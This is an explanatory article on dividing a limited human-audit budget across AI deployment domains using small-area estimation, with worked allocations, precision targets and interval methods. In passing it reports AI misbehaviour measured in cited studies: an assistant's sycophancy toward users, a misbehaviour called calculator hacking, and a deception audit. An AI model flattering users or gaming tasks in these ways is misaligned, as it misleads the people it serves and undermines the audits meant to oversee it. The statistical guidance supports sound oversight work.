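# Dividing a human-audit budget across AI deployment domains with small area estimation

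## The estimation problem behind an audit budget

Small area estimation is a branch of survey statistics that produces estimates for many subgroups of a population at once, even when the survey has reached only a few members of some of them. Statisticians usually use it to estimate figures such as poverty by county or disease by health district. An organisation that runs an AI system in many settings has a similar problem. It logs millions of interactions a month but can pay people to read only a few thousand of them. It wants to know how often the system produces harmful output in each setting, including those that account for very little of the traffic.

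A transcript is one recorded interaction with the AI system, and it is the unit that a human reviewer reads and labels. A domain is a deployment setting (a product, use, language or user group) for which the organisation wants a separate harmful-output rate. This rate is the share of the domain's transcripts that a careful human reviewer would label harmful under a written policy. The audit budget is the total number of transcripts that people can review in one round, and it must be divided among the domains.

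### What an overall rate hides

A single rate for the whole system weights each domain by its traffic, so it mostly describes the busiest domains and can hide high rates in smaller ones. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) starts from a random sample of 1 million conversations with its assistant Claude and narrows it to about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. Claude was sycophantic, agreeing with or praising the user too readily, in 9% of these, but the rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so these figures imply that they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anthropic focused its retraining on relationships, which it could not have identified as a priority from the overall rate alone.

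A second dataset shows a steeper contrast. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for such distortion, compared with roughly 5% for healthcare and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. Software development made up about 40% of usage, so it pulls the overall rate down towards its own.

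Language models did the labelling, so neither set of figures is quite a harmful-output rate. Anthropic had people check only a small subset of the sycophancy grades. Sharma and colleagues report that their classifier came within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that still leaves room for disagreement about what counts as moderate. An automated judge, which is a language model or classifier that labels every transcript cheaply but with errors, makes a sample of a million affordable. The audit budget is tight because human review at that scale is too expensive.

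OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety results by category, but these are not domain rates. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The scores are useful for comparing two models, but multiplying them by a month's traffic would not give a valid count of harmful transcripts.

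### Populations, frames and direct estimates

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) treats AI evaluation as a finite-population sampling problem, which is also the natural starting point for an audit. The population is every transcript the audit aims to describe, such as all interactions in one month. Each transcript either breaks the written policy or does not, so each domain has a fixed true violation rate, which the organisation would know if reviewers read every transcript.

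The sampling frame is the list or log from which auditors actually draw transcripts, and it rarely matches the population exactly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. For most of their experiments the traffic they could draw on left out:

- temporary chats and employee traffic;
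- Enterprise accounts, the API and the coding product Codex;
- conversations with file attachments;
- users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models.

They say their rates are most representative of this filtered subset. Reviewing more samples does not fix this gap in coverage, because a domain outside the sampling frame still gets no estimate, and the estimate for a domain half inside it describes only that half.

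Auditors need to draw a probability sample from the frame, one in which every transcript has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the image-sharing platform Pinterest that samples the content people viewed each day. Items that many people saw, and items that a risk model scores as suspicious, have a higher chance of selection. Because the system records these chances, the estimate can weight each item by the inverse of its chance, so that sampling risky items more heavily does not inflate the estimated rate.

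When reviews start from a user complaint or a safety flag, nobody knows what chance a given transcript had of being reviewed. Kawano and colleagues tested the consequences on PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated the responses they got from language models. They made responses that the user had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the rest, then computed averages as though the sampling had been random. The bias persisted as the number of labels grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time. An organisation whose reviewers mostly read flagged transcripts therefore cannot estimate its harmful-output rate by having them read more of the same.

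Given a probability sample, the simplest course is to take each domain alone. A direct estimate uses reviewed transcripts from that domain only. If reviewers read n transcripts picked at random from the domain and label x of them harmful, the direct estimate is x/n. Another random draw would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how different: it is the standard deviation of the estimate over all the samples that the same procedure could have drawn. For a domain with true rate p, the variance of the direct estimate is

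p(1−p)/n

and the standard error is the square root of that. With a true rate of 3% and 400 reviews, the variance is 0.03 × 0.97 / 400, or about 0.000073, and the standard error is 0.0085, which is 0.85 percentage points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times the reviews.

That formula treats the sample as a negligible part of the domain. When reviewers draw n transcripts without replacement from a domain of N, the variance is multiplied by 1 − n/N, known as the finite-population correction. *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* (Pfeffermann, 2013) includes this correction in the standard variance of a direct estimate. Transcripts already read add no uncertainty, so reading all of them gives a standard error of zero. For 400 reviews out of 1,500 transcripts, the correction cuts the standard error by about 14%. It applies only if the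 audit aims to describe the month's logged transcripts themselves.

Pfeffermann concedes that the term "small area" is confusing, because the problem is the size of the sample in the area, not the size of the area itself. The areas can also be social groups or types of industry rather than places. Wakefield, Okonek and Pedersen (2020), in *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes*, likewise define the field by its sparse or missing data. The domain's population N affects the variance only through the finite-population correction. At a true rate of 3%, 400 reviews give a standard error of 0.850 points in a domain of 60,000 transcripts and 0.853 points in a domain of 60 million. A domain with ten reviews is therefore a small area even if it is enormous, and reviewers can keep a tiny domain from being one by reading all of it. Low-traffic domains are usually the small areas because they tend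 to get smaller samples.

### Six domains and 2,400 reviews

Suppose an organisation runs one assistant in six domains and can afford 2,400 human reviews a month. The figures are hypothetical.

| Domain | Transcripts per month | Anticipated harmful-output rate | Harmful transcripts implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 2,000,000 | 0.5% | 10,000 |
| Coding agent | 800,000 | 0.2% | 1,600 |
| Customer support | 300,000 | 0.5% | 1,500 |
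| Companionship | 60,000 | 3% | 1,800 |
| Medical information | 20,000 | 2% | 400 |
| School tutoring | 1,500 | 1% | 15 |
| All domains | 3,181,500 | 0.48% | 15,315 |

The anticipated rates are guesses, perhaps from an earlier audit or a pilot. Planning requires them because p appears in the formula for the standard error, but they are used only to set the sample size. For some kinds of harm, they would be too high. Williams and colleagues measured one misbehaviour, which they call calculator hacking, at 35.2 per 100,000 in ChatGPT traffic after the release of GPT-5.4. At that rate, a random sample of 2,400 transcripts would contain less than one case on average.

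Companionship's harmful-transcript rate is more than six times the overall 0.48%, and the domain produces about 12% of the harmful transcripts from under 2% of the traffic. If its rate doubled to 6%, another 1,800 people a month would have a harmful conversation (counting one person per transcript), but the overall rate would rise only from 0.48% to 0.54%. That increase is too small to detect, because the overall rate has a standard error of about 0.14 points even when all 2,400 reviews are used to estimate it.

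Proportional allocation divides the reviews among domains according to their share of the traffic. Wakefield and colleagues favour it for estimating totals across a whole population, and it works well for estimating the overall rate. Equal allocation gives every domain 400 reviews. The standard errors below are in percentage points and omit the finite-population correction. The correction matters only for school tutoring at 400 reviews, where it would reduce the standard error from 0.50 to 0.43.

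| Domain | Proportional: reviews | Standard error | Equal: reviews | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 1,509 | 0.18 | 400 | 0.35 |
| Coding agent | 603 | 0.18 | 400 | 0.22 |
| Customer support | 226 | 0.47 | 400 | 0.35 |
| Companionship | 45 | 2.54 | 400 | 0.85 |
| Medical information | 15 | 3.61 | 400 | 0.70 |
| School tutoring | 1 | 9.95 | 400 | 0.50 |

(Rounding leaves one review of the proportional allocation unassigned.)

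Proportional allocation gives the domains in the bottom half of the table too few reviews for a useful estimate. The 45 companionship reviews would find between one and two harmful transcripts on average, but about one time in four they would find none, and the estimated rate for the organisation's riskiest domain would be zero. The 15 medical information reviews would find none about three times in four. The single school tutoring review can only give an estimate of 0% or 100%, and the organisation can guarantee even that review only by setting it aside in advance. Pfeffermann notes that a domain's sample size is random unless the plan fixes it, and a simple random sample of 2,400 from the whole log would include no school tutoring about a third of the time.

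Kawano and colleagues also allocated labels in proportion to domain size and got workable samples, with about 108 labels per domain across the 63 domains they made from PRISM. But they labelled 10% of the population, whereas the 2,400 reviews in the running example cover less than 0.1%.

Surveys that have to report on individual provinces, or on urban and rural areas separately, often abandon proportional allocation to reach similar precision in each, as Wakefield and colleagues explain. Equal allocation is the crudest way to do this, and it gives the small domains enough reviews to avoid absurd estimates. But the standard error for companionship is still 0.85 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 3% run from 1.3% to 4.7%, so a true rise from 3% to 4% between one month and the next would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. Halving that standard error would take 1,600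 reviews, two thirds of the budget.

This improvement takes reviews away from the other domains. The standard error for general chat, which produces about two thirds of all harmful transcripts, nearly doubles. The coding agent loses a third of its reviews, and the remaining 400 have a 45% chance of including no harmful transcripts. In school tutoring, reviewers read more than a quarter of all transcripts to track about 15 harmful ones. Equal numbers of reviews also don't give equal precision, because the variance depends on p as well as on n. The standard errors under equal allocation range from 0.22 to 0.85 points.

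Disproportionate sampling also biases the overall rate if the labels are simply pooled. Pooling the 2,400 labels from the equal allocation gives an expected rate of 1.2%, two and a half times the true figure, because half of the reviews come from three domains with under 3% of the traffic. The correct overall estimate weights each domain's rate by its share of transcripts. Wakefield and colleagues show a mild case from Malawi's 2015–16 health survey, which oversampled urban areas, where HIV is more common. Among women aged 15 to 29, the unweighted estimate of HIV prevalence was 6.28% and the weighted estimate was 6.18%.

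### Fixed targets or a fixed budget

Proportional and equal allocation are rules of thumb that ignore how the estimates will be used. In *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada*, Hidiroglou describes the choice of sample size as a balance between too small a sample, which gives unreliable estimates, and too large a one, which wastes money and effort. An audit planner can fix either the reliability of the estimates or the budget and solve for the other.

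One way is for the organisation to set a precision target for each domain, which is the largest error it will allow in the estimated rate, usually stated as a standard error. It then finds the numbers of reviews that meet every target at the lowest total cost. If a review in domain i costs cᵢ, the organisation minimises the sum of cᵢnᵢ while keeping each domain's standard error at or below its target and nᵢ no greater than Nᵢ. Costs can differ between domains, since a medical transcript may need a clinician to read it. The solution determines the total cost and may require more than 2,400 reviews.

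The alternative is to fix the budget at 2,400 reviews and make the estimates as precise as possible. The planner must then choose how to judge precision across six standard errors. Minimising the variance of the overall rate will send most of the reviews to general chat, while minimising the largest standard error in any domain will send more to companionship than to any other domain. Kawano and colleagues made a similar choice when they scored their estimators, counting every domain equally on a benchmark and weighting domains by traffic share on PRISM.

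The two problems are closely related. If the planner scales all the targets by a common factor until meeting them takes a minimum of exactly 2,400 reviews, the resulting allocation also solves the fixed-budget problem of minimising the worst ratio of standard error to target. In practice, fixed targets require someone to state beforehand how much error would make a domain's rate useless, and they let the planner see when a budget is too small to meet them. A fixed-budget calculation produces an allocation for any budget, even one too small to give a single domain a usable rate. Under either formulation, direct estimates may require too many reviews in the small domains. Small area models can reduce the number needed by borrowing strength, that is, by using data from other domains to improve one domain's estimate.

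## Choosing a precision target for each domain

A precision target depends on what the organisation will do with the estimate. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) notes that people use the rates from AI audits to compare systems, track regressions and decide on deployment, and it advises auditors to divide test cases according to the claims they intend to make. An organisation with several domains might want to rank them, trigger a fix in one, certify that a rate is below a limit, or detect a change.

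### What the estimate is for

Ranking two domains depends on the difference between their rates. When the samples are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. If each domain has a standard error of 0.5 points, the difference has a standard error of 0.71 points, and the domains must be about 1.4 points apart before the gap exceeds two standard errors. Companionship, at an anticipated 3%, would rank reliably above the coding agent at 0.2%, but not above medical information at 2%. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and recommends sorting models into risk tiers instead of a strict order, because some neighbouring models had overlapping intervals. Tiers are probably enough for an organisation deciding where to send its engineers, and they require far fewer reviews.

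When an estimate is used to trigger a fix, its standard error must be small compared with the distance between the true rate and the threshold for action. Suppose the organisation retrains the companionship product whenever the estimated rate exceeds 4%. If the sample is large enough to give a standard error of 0.5 points at a true rate of 3%, the estimate will exceed 4% by chance, causing a false alarm, about 3% of the time. If the true rate rises to 5%, the audit will miss the problem about 5% of the time. With the 400 reviews each domain gets under equal allocation, false alarms rise to about 10% and misses to more than 20%.

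Detecting a change in a rate can take far more trials than certifying that the rate is below a limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 trials with no harmful outputs are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 trials in each of the two samples. An organisation can set the smallest change over time worth noticing separately for each kind of harm, as Dobi and colleagues do at Pinterest, where a weekly change above that threshold pages the engineer on call.

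### Absolute and relative error

An absolute target fixes the standard error itself. If τ is the largest standard error the organisation will accept, setting p(1−p)/n equal to τ² and solving for n gives

n = p(1−p)/τ²

A relative target fixes the standard error as a share of the rate, a ratio called the coefficient of variation (CV). Dutey-Magni (2018), in *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Planning Hierarchical Bayes Small Area Estimates*, gives 20% as the conventional ceiling in official statistics. Replacing τ with CV × p gives

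n = p(1−p)/(CV × p)² = (1−p)/(p × CV²)

For the coding agent, an absolute target of 0.5 percentage points requires 0.002 × 0.998 / 0.005², or 80 reviews. A relative target of 20% requires 0.998 / (0.002 × 0.04), or 12,475 reviews. The table shows both sample sizes for all six domains, before any finite-population correction.

| Domain | Anticipated rate | Reviews for a standard error of 0.5 points | Reviews for a relative error of 20% |
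|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.5% | 199 | 4,975 |
| Coding agent | 0.2% | 80 | 12,475 |
| Customer support | 0.5% | 199 | 4,975 |
| Companionship | 3% | 1,164 | 808 |
| Medical information | 2% | 784 | 1,225 |
| School tutoring | 1% | 396 | 2,475 |

Switching from the absolute target to the relative one reverses the order of the domains by reviews needed, because p is in the numerator of the absolute formula and the denominator of the relative one. Companionship goes from needing the most reviews to needing the fewest. The relative target also implies an expected number of harmful transcripts. Multiplying n by p gives (1−p)/CV², which is about 25 for every domain when the CV is 20%. If two transcripts in a thousand are harmful, reviewers must read more than 12,000 to expect to find 25. School tutoring would need more reviews than it has transcripts in a month, which is a sign that the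 uncorrected formula no longer applies there.

Statisticians disagree about whether a precision target for rare events should be absolute or relative. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, favour relative error, because an absolute margin that seems small can be many times larger than the rate. A planner who expects a rate of 1% and accepts a margin of 4 percentage points either way would calculate that they need a sample of 24. The usual 95% interval from such a sample would contain the true rate only 21% of the time. McGrath and Burke recommend a 95% margin between 10% and 50% of the rate. A CV of 20% corresponds to a margin of 39% of the rate, which is within that range.

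CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide for analysts of a US health survey, says that relative measures can be too strict for very small proportions. The publication standards it describes ignore relative width if the 95% interval is no more than 5 percentage points wide. That allowance is generous for an AI audit, where one harmful transcript in 150 reviews would pass with an interval from about 0.02% to 3.7%.

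The choice depends on whether anyone would act differently on a rate of 0.2% than on a rate of 0.4%. An organisation that intervenes when a domain's rate reaches several percent would treat the two the same, so an absolute target saves it thousands of unnecessary reviews. The difference matters to an organisation that has to report how many people its coding agent harmed, because it amounts to 1,600 transcripts a month.

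If the anticipated rate is too low, the sample will be too small under an absolute target and larger than necessary under a relative one. For example, if the coding agent's true rate were 2%, its 80 reviews would give a standard error of 1.6 points, three times the absolute target. A cautious planner therefore rounds the anticipated rate up for an absolute target and down for a relative one.

Both formulas assume that auditors draw transcripts one at a time. If they instead draw users and read several transcripts from each, labels for the same user tend to agree, so each extra transcript adds less information. The standard correction, which Kaur applies to families of similar test prompts, multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of transcripts read per user and ρ is the correlation between labels for the same user. With ten transcripts per user and a correlation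 of 0.1, companionship would need about 2,212 reviews instead of 1,164.

### Showing that a rate is below a limit

To certify a domain, the organisation sets a target for the upper confidence bound on its rate. The simplest case is a clean sample, in which reviewers read n transcripts and find none harmful. If the true rate were p, a clean sample would occur with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The organisation can rule out rates at or above a limit L with 95% confidence when a clean sample would have had at most a 5% chance at L:

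(1−L)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1−L)

For a limit of 0.1%, this gives 2,995 reviews. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, the upper bound after n clean reviews is roughly 3/n (the rule of three). Even if the organisation in the running example used all 2,400 reviews on one domain and found nothing harmful, it could claim only that the rate was below 0.125%.

Planning for a clean sample is also optimistic. A domain with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would yield 2,995 clean reviews only 22% of the time. If reviewers find one harmful transcript, they need about 4,740 reviews in total to support the same claim. This sample size is therefore practical for certifying a domain only when its true rate is far below the limit.

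Certifying several domains at once takes still more reviews, because each has its own chance of a false pass. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes a common remedy, dividing the permitted error probability among the limits under test. If the organisation wants 95% confidence that all six of its domains are below 0.1%, each domain gets an error probability of 0.05/6 and needs 4,786 clean reviews.

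Social media companies have long published figures for harms this rare. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe Facebook policies violated by between one item in 10,000 and one in 100,000. On many days the labelled sample contained no violations, so the company reported an upper bound on the rate to regulators. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of what people saw on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10% to 0.11% two quarters earlier. Estimating a rate of 0.075% to within 0.005 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 1.15 million reviews under simple random sampling. An organisation with a few thousand reviews cannot track rates this low and has to settle for an upper bound.

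### Intervals when reviewers find few harmful transcripts

After the audit, the organisation needs an interval around each estimate. The usual choice is the normal, or Wald, interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The true rate is unknown, so analysts calculate the standard error from the estimated rate. This is a problem when harmful transcripts are rare. *Design-based composite estimation of small proportions in small domains* (Čiginas, 2022) explains that a sample that underestimates the rate also underestimates the variance of the estimate, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is too low. A sample with no harmful transcripts gives a standard error of zero and therefore an interval of zero width.

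*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests the normal interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies in large samples, on small language-model evaluations. In simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The simulations drew true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so few were close to zero, where coverage is worse. With 400 reviews of the coding agent at a true rate of 0.2%, the normal interval contains the truth only about 55% of the time, mainly because 45% of samples are clean and give an interval of zero width.

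There are three common replacements:

- The Wilson interval keeps every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, with the standard error calculated at the candidate rate instead of the estimated one.
- The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly and guarantees at least 95% coverage.
- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over rates, updates it with the labels and takes the middle 95% of the result. With a uniform prior and x harmful transcripts in n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x).

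If reviewers read 100 medical information transcripts and the rate of harmful ones is 2%, as anticipated, they would find two on average, but about 13% of the time they would find none.

| 95% interval | 2 harmful in 100 | 0 harmful in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.74% to 4.74% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.55% to 7.00% | 0% to 3.70% |
| Exact | 0.24% to 7.04% | 0% to 3.62% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.62% to 6.97% | 0.03% to 3.59% |

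The three replacements nearly agree on the upper end of the interval, which matters most for safety, while the normal interval puts it more than 2 points lower. The rule of three gives 3% for the clean sample because it places the whole 5% error on one side. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider the exact one too wide. McGrath and Burke find that planning with the exact interval requires about 40% more observations for the same relative margin. The Wilson interval is a sensible default for routine estimates, but the exact interval's guarantee seems worth the extra width when certifying a limit, where a false pass is the error to avoid.

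The uniform prior can overestimate the harm rate when harm is rare, because it has the same effect as adding one harmful and one harmless review to the data. After 80 clean reviews of the coding agent, the Bayesian average would be 1.2%, six times the anticipated rate. Torabi and colleagues faced a similar problem when they grouped Facebook content into buckets by risk score. They divided a single added violation among the buckets so that the prior would not grow with the number of buckets.

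Some organisations may prefer to act only once the lower end of the interval exceeds a limit, which protects product teams from false alarms. This rule works poorly for rare harms. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the exact lower bound is often zero unless the sample is extremely large, so the organisation might never act. When the sample contains no harms, it is more honest to report an upper limit than zero. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many documents match a query and, when it finds no matches in its sample, shows users "fewer than" the upper limit instead of zero.

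### Severity weights

A harmful-output rate counts a rude reply and a dangerous drug dose equally, so it can miss improvement when failures become less severe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) graded unsafe responses on a four-level scale that combined the severity of the content with the likelihood of real-world harm. Models trained with its method produced unsafe content less often, and their remaining failures were milder.

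The obvious response is to give graver harms larger weights and estimate the average weight per transcript. This makes the estimate much noisier. Suppose 2.9% of companionship transcripts contain an ordinary harm with weight 1, and 0.1% contain a grave one with weight 20. The weighted average is 0.049, and about 41% of it comes from the grave cases. The variance of a single transcript's weight is the average squared weight minus the squared average:

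0.029 × 1² + 0.001 × 20² − 0.049² ≈ 0.427

Grave cases account for more than 90% of that variance. With 1,164 reviews, the relative error is 39%, compared with 17% for the unweighted rate. Reducing it to 17% would take about 6,400 reviews. The estimate depends heavily on whether the sample contains a grave case, and 31% of samples would contain none.

It is usually better to estimate the overall rate with a standard-error target and to give grave harms their own upper bound. Auditors can also set smaller standard-error targets for domains where mistakes do more damage, but this requires many more reviews. Halving the target for medical information to 0.25 points would raise its requirement from 784 reviews to 3,136.

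Grading severity requires experts and a definition of harm that includes omissions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate possible actions in real requests for specialist advice, using harm levels from the World Health Organization. Following the models' recommendations carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test the patient needed. A written review policy that covers only dangerous statements would miss most of them. Wu and colleagues built a fixed benchmark partly because they think sampled review cannot systematically detect rare but severe failures. A benchmark can expose such failures but can't show how common they are in a product's own traffic.

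### Who sets the target

The formulas convert a target into a number of reviews. The target is a judgement about how much harm may go unnoticed, and the team that runs a product has an incentive to choose a loose one, since it allows a smaller audit that costs less and is less likely to find a problem. Kaur proposes that organisations register the harm categories, the rates they intend to detect and their decision criteria before deciding whether to deploy, and that independent evaluators check whether the design can support the intended claim. Dutey-Magni points out that quality standards that a law or funder imposes may cover only some domains, in which case the others can have looser targets.

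For rare and grave harms, the limit should come from people who answer for the consequences, such as clinicians, a safety board or a regulator. They don't need to know statistics. Kaur shows how to derive the required evidence from the cost of releasing an unsafe model relative to the cost of an unnecessary delay. A regulator who sets that ratio at 100 and initially considers harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely would need 9,204 trials without harm before accepting the lower rate. If both rates were ten times smaller, the regulator would need 92,097 trials. When no possible budget could cover the required sample, the organisation should say that its audit can't certify that the harm is within the limit and look for other evidence, including deliberate searches for bad cases.

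Greater precision also stops being worthwhile at some point, because a standard error covers only sampling error. When Fogliato and colleagues audited a model for deception in simulated conversations, fresh runs of the same scenarios gave compliance rates from 82% to 87%. Changing the automated judge on identical transcripts moved the rate from 80% to 95%. Human reviewers disagree as well. If two review teams working from the same policy would differ by a point on companionship, quadrupling the reviews to halve the standard error would achieve little.

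The organisation in the running example wants to know which domains have rates of several percent and need fixing, so it adopts an absolute target, a standard error of 0.5 percentage points in every domain. Before any finite-population correction, meeting this target in all six domains takes 2,822 reviews, 422 more than the budget. The 20% relative target would take 26,933 reviews, eleven times the budget. The absolute target gives little information about the safest domains. There is an 85% chance that the coding agent's 80 reviews will contain no harmful transcript, in which case the organisation could report only that the rate is below 3.7%. If it needs a stronger claim, it must set a separate upper-bound target for that domain.

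## The cheapest allocation when each domain stands on its own sample

A standard error of 0.5 points in all six domains takes 2,822 reviews by the uncorrected formula, against a budget of 2,400. The finite-population correction lowers that number a little. With the correction included, the problem is to minimise the total cost Σ cᵢnᵢ while keeping each domain's variance within its limit:

pᵢ(1−pᵢ)/nᵢ × (1 − nᵢ/Nᵢ) ≤ τᵢ²

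If the organisation also reports a rate for the whole system, it can limit that variance too. With Wᵢ as domain i's share of all transcripts, the overall limit is

Σ Wᵢ² × pᵢ(1−pᵢ)/nᵢ × (1 − nᵢ/Nᵢ) ≤ τ₀²

Without the overall limit, the problem splits into six separate ones, because a direct estimate gains nothing from reviews in other domains. Each domain gets just enough reviews to meet its own target. The cost per review changes the bill but not the allocation, so an expensive clinician doesn't reduce the number of medical transcripts that someone has to read. If n₀ is the uncorrected sample size p(1−p)/τ², the corrected one is

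n = n₀/(1 + n₀/N)

| Domain | Transcripts per month | Uncorrected reviews | Corrected reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 2,000,000 | 199 | 199 |
| Coding agent | 800,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Customer support | 300,000 | 199 | 199 |
| Companionship | 60,000 | 1,164 | 1,142 |
| Medical information | 20,000 | 784 | 755 |
| School tutoring | 1,500 | 396 | 314 |
| All domains | 3,181,500 | 2,822 | 2,689 |

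The correction saves 133 reviews, 82 of them in school tutoring, where reviewers would still read a fifth of the month's transcripts. The total is 289 reviews over budget. With a simple random sample in each domain, no allocation with fewer reviews meets all six targets. Companionship and medical information account for 71% of the reviews but 2.5% of the traffic.

### Neyman allocation and the overall rate

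Most textbook advice on dividing a sample solves a different problem, in which only the overall limit matters. Let Sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1−pᵢ)) be the standard deviation of a single label in domain i. One more review there lowers the overall variance by about Wᵢ²Sᵢ²/nᵢ². Moving a review from a domain where this reduction is smaller to one where it is larger improves the estimate, so at the optimum the reductions are equal and nᵢ is proportional to WᵢSᵢ. Jerzy Neyman published this rule, called Neyman allocation, in 1934. *Two-stage Sampling Design and Sample Selection with the R package R2BEAT* (Barcaroli, Fasulo and colleagues, 2022) traces the result back to a 1923 paper by Tschuprow and also gives a version with costs, in which nᵢ is proportional to WᵢSᵢ/√cᵢ. If reviews in one domain become four times as expensive, its sample halves relative to the others.

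For 2,400 reviews at equal cost, Neyman allocation gives general chat 1,603, the coding agent 406, customer support 241, companionship 116, medical information 32 and school tutoring two. Companionship gets more than the 45 reviews it had under proportional allocation, but its standard error is still 1.58 points, and medical information's is 2.47. The small domains get few reviews because Wᵢ varies far more than Sᵢ. General chat has more than 1,300 times the traffic of school tutoring, while the largest Sᵢ is less than four times the smallest. A large error in a tiny domain hardly changes the overall rate, so minimising the overall error does almost nothing to prevent it.

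Even for the overall rate, Neyman allocation is only modestly more precise than proportional allocation here. The standard error is 0.135 points under Neyman allocation, 0.141 under proportional allocation and 0.23 when every domain gets 400 reviews.

Studies of language-model evaluation have found similar patterns. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) estimated how many of 8,000 benchmark questions OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered correctly. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated people checking a sample from each group. With 200 labels, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of labels, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. The Neyman figure is a best case because the allocation used the true variances, which an auditor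 would not know. Equal allocation did badly because most answers fell into a few groups, so many labels went to groups with few answers. A simple random sample of 200, without groups, would have had an error of about 2.8 points.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They ran a smaller, cheaper model ten times on each question, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and used its consistency to approximate the unknown variances. On one benchmark, the mean squared error was about 91% of a simple random sample's under both equal and proportional allocation, and 84% under approximate Neyman allocation. Equal allocation did no harm here, probably because four of the five groups were the same size by design. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 23% fewer labels on average than simple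 random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

Both studies measure the error in one overall score, so they are poor guides for estimating a rate for each domain. An auditor who concluded from Choi and colleagues that proportional allocation beats equal allocation would read 45 companionship transcripts and one from school tutoring. Survey statisticians face the same problem. James, Pont and Sova (2003), writing about business surveys at the UK's Office for National Statistics, describe Neyman allocation as the usual method but list estimates for domains among the reasons to look beyond "the overall standard error of one estimate".

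### Many limits at once

Choudhry, Rao and Hidiroglou (2012), in *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation*, combine the two kinds of limit by minimising the total sample size subject to a largest allowed coefficient of variation (CV) in each stratum and another for the whole population. A stratum is a group from which the planner draws a separate sample, and in the running example each domain is one stratum. They solve the problem numerically and test the method on data from Canada's monthly survey of retail trade. The same approach works with absolute limits.

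In the running example, the 2,689 reviews give the overall rate a standard error of 0.34 percentage points, which is large for a rate of 0.48%. Suppose the organisation sets an overall limit of 0.2 points on that standard error. The cheapest allocation then gives each domain its own minimum or a Neyman share, whichever is larger, and scales up the Neyman shares until the limit is met. General chat rises from 199 reviews to 654 and the coding agent from 80 to 166, while the other four domains stay at their minimums. This brings the total to 3,230, but the 541 extra reviews add little to what the organisation knows about its riskiest domains, so the rest of the example has no overall limit.

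The best allocation is harder to calculate when the audit measures several kinds of harm and each domain contains several strata, such as languages. Dangerous advice might be concentrated in one language and sexual content in another, so the best division of the reviews would differ between the two harms. Falorsi and Righi write that an allocation that is optimal for one characteristic is generally far from optimal for others.

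Bethel (1989), in *Sample allocation in multivariate surveys*, gives a method for handling all the limits together. Each limit k gets a multiplier λₖ, which works like a price and is zero for any limit that the allocation meets with room to spare. If aₖₕ/nₕ is what stratum h contributes to the variance under limit k, the best nₕ is proportional to

√(Σₖ λₖaₖₕ / cₕ)

This is Neyman's formula with a combination of variances in place of a single variance. An algorithm adjusts the multipliers until the allocation meets every limit at the lowest cost.

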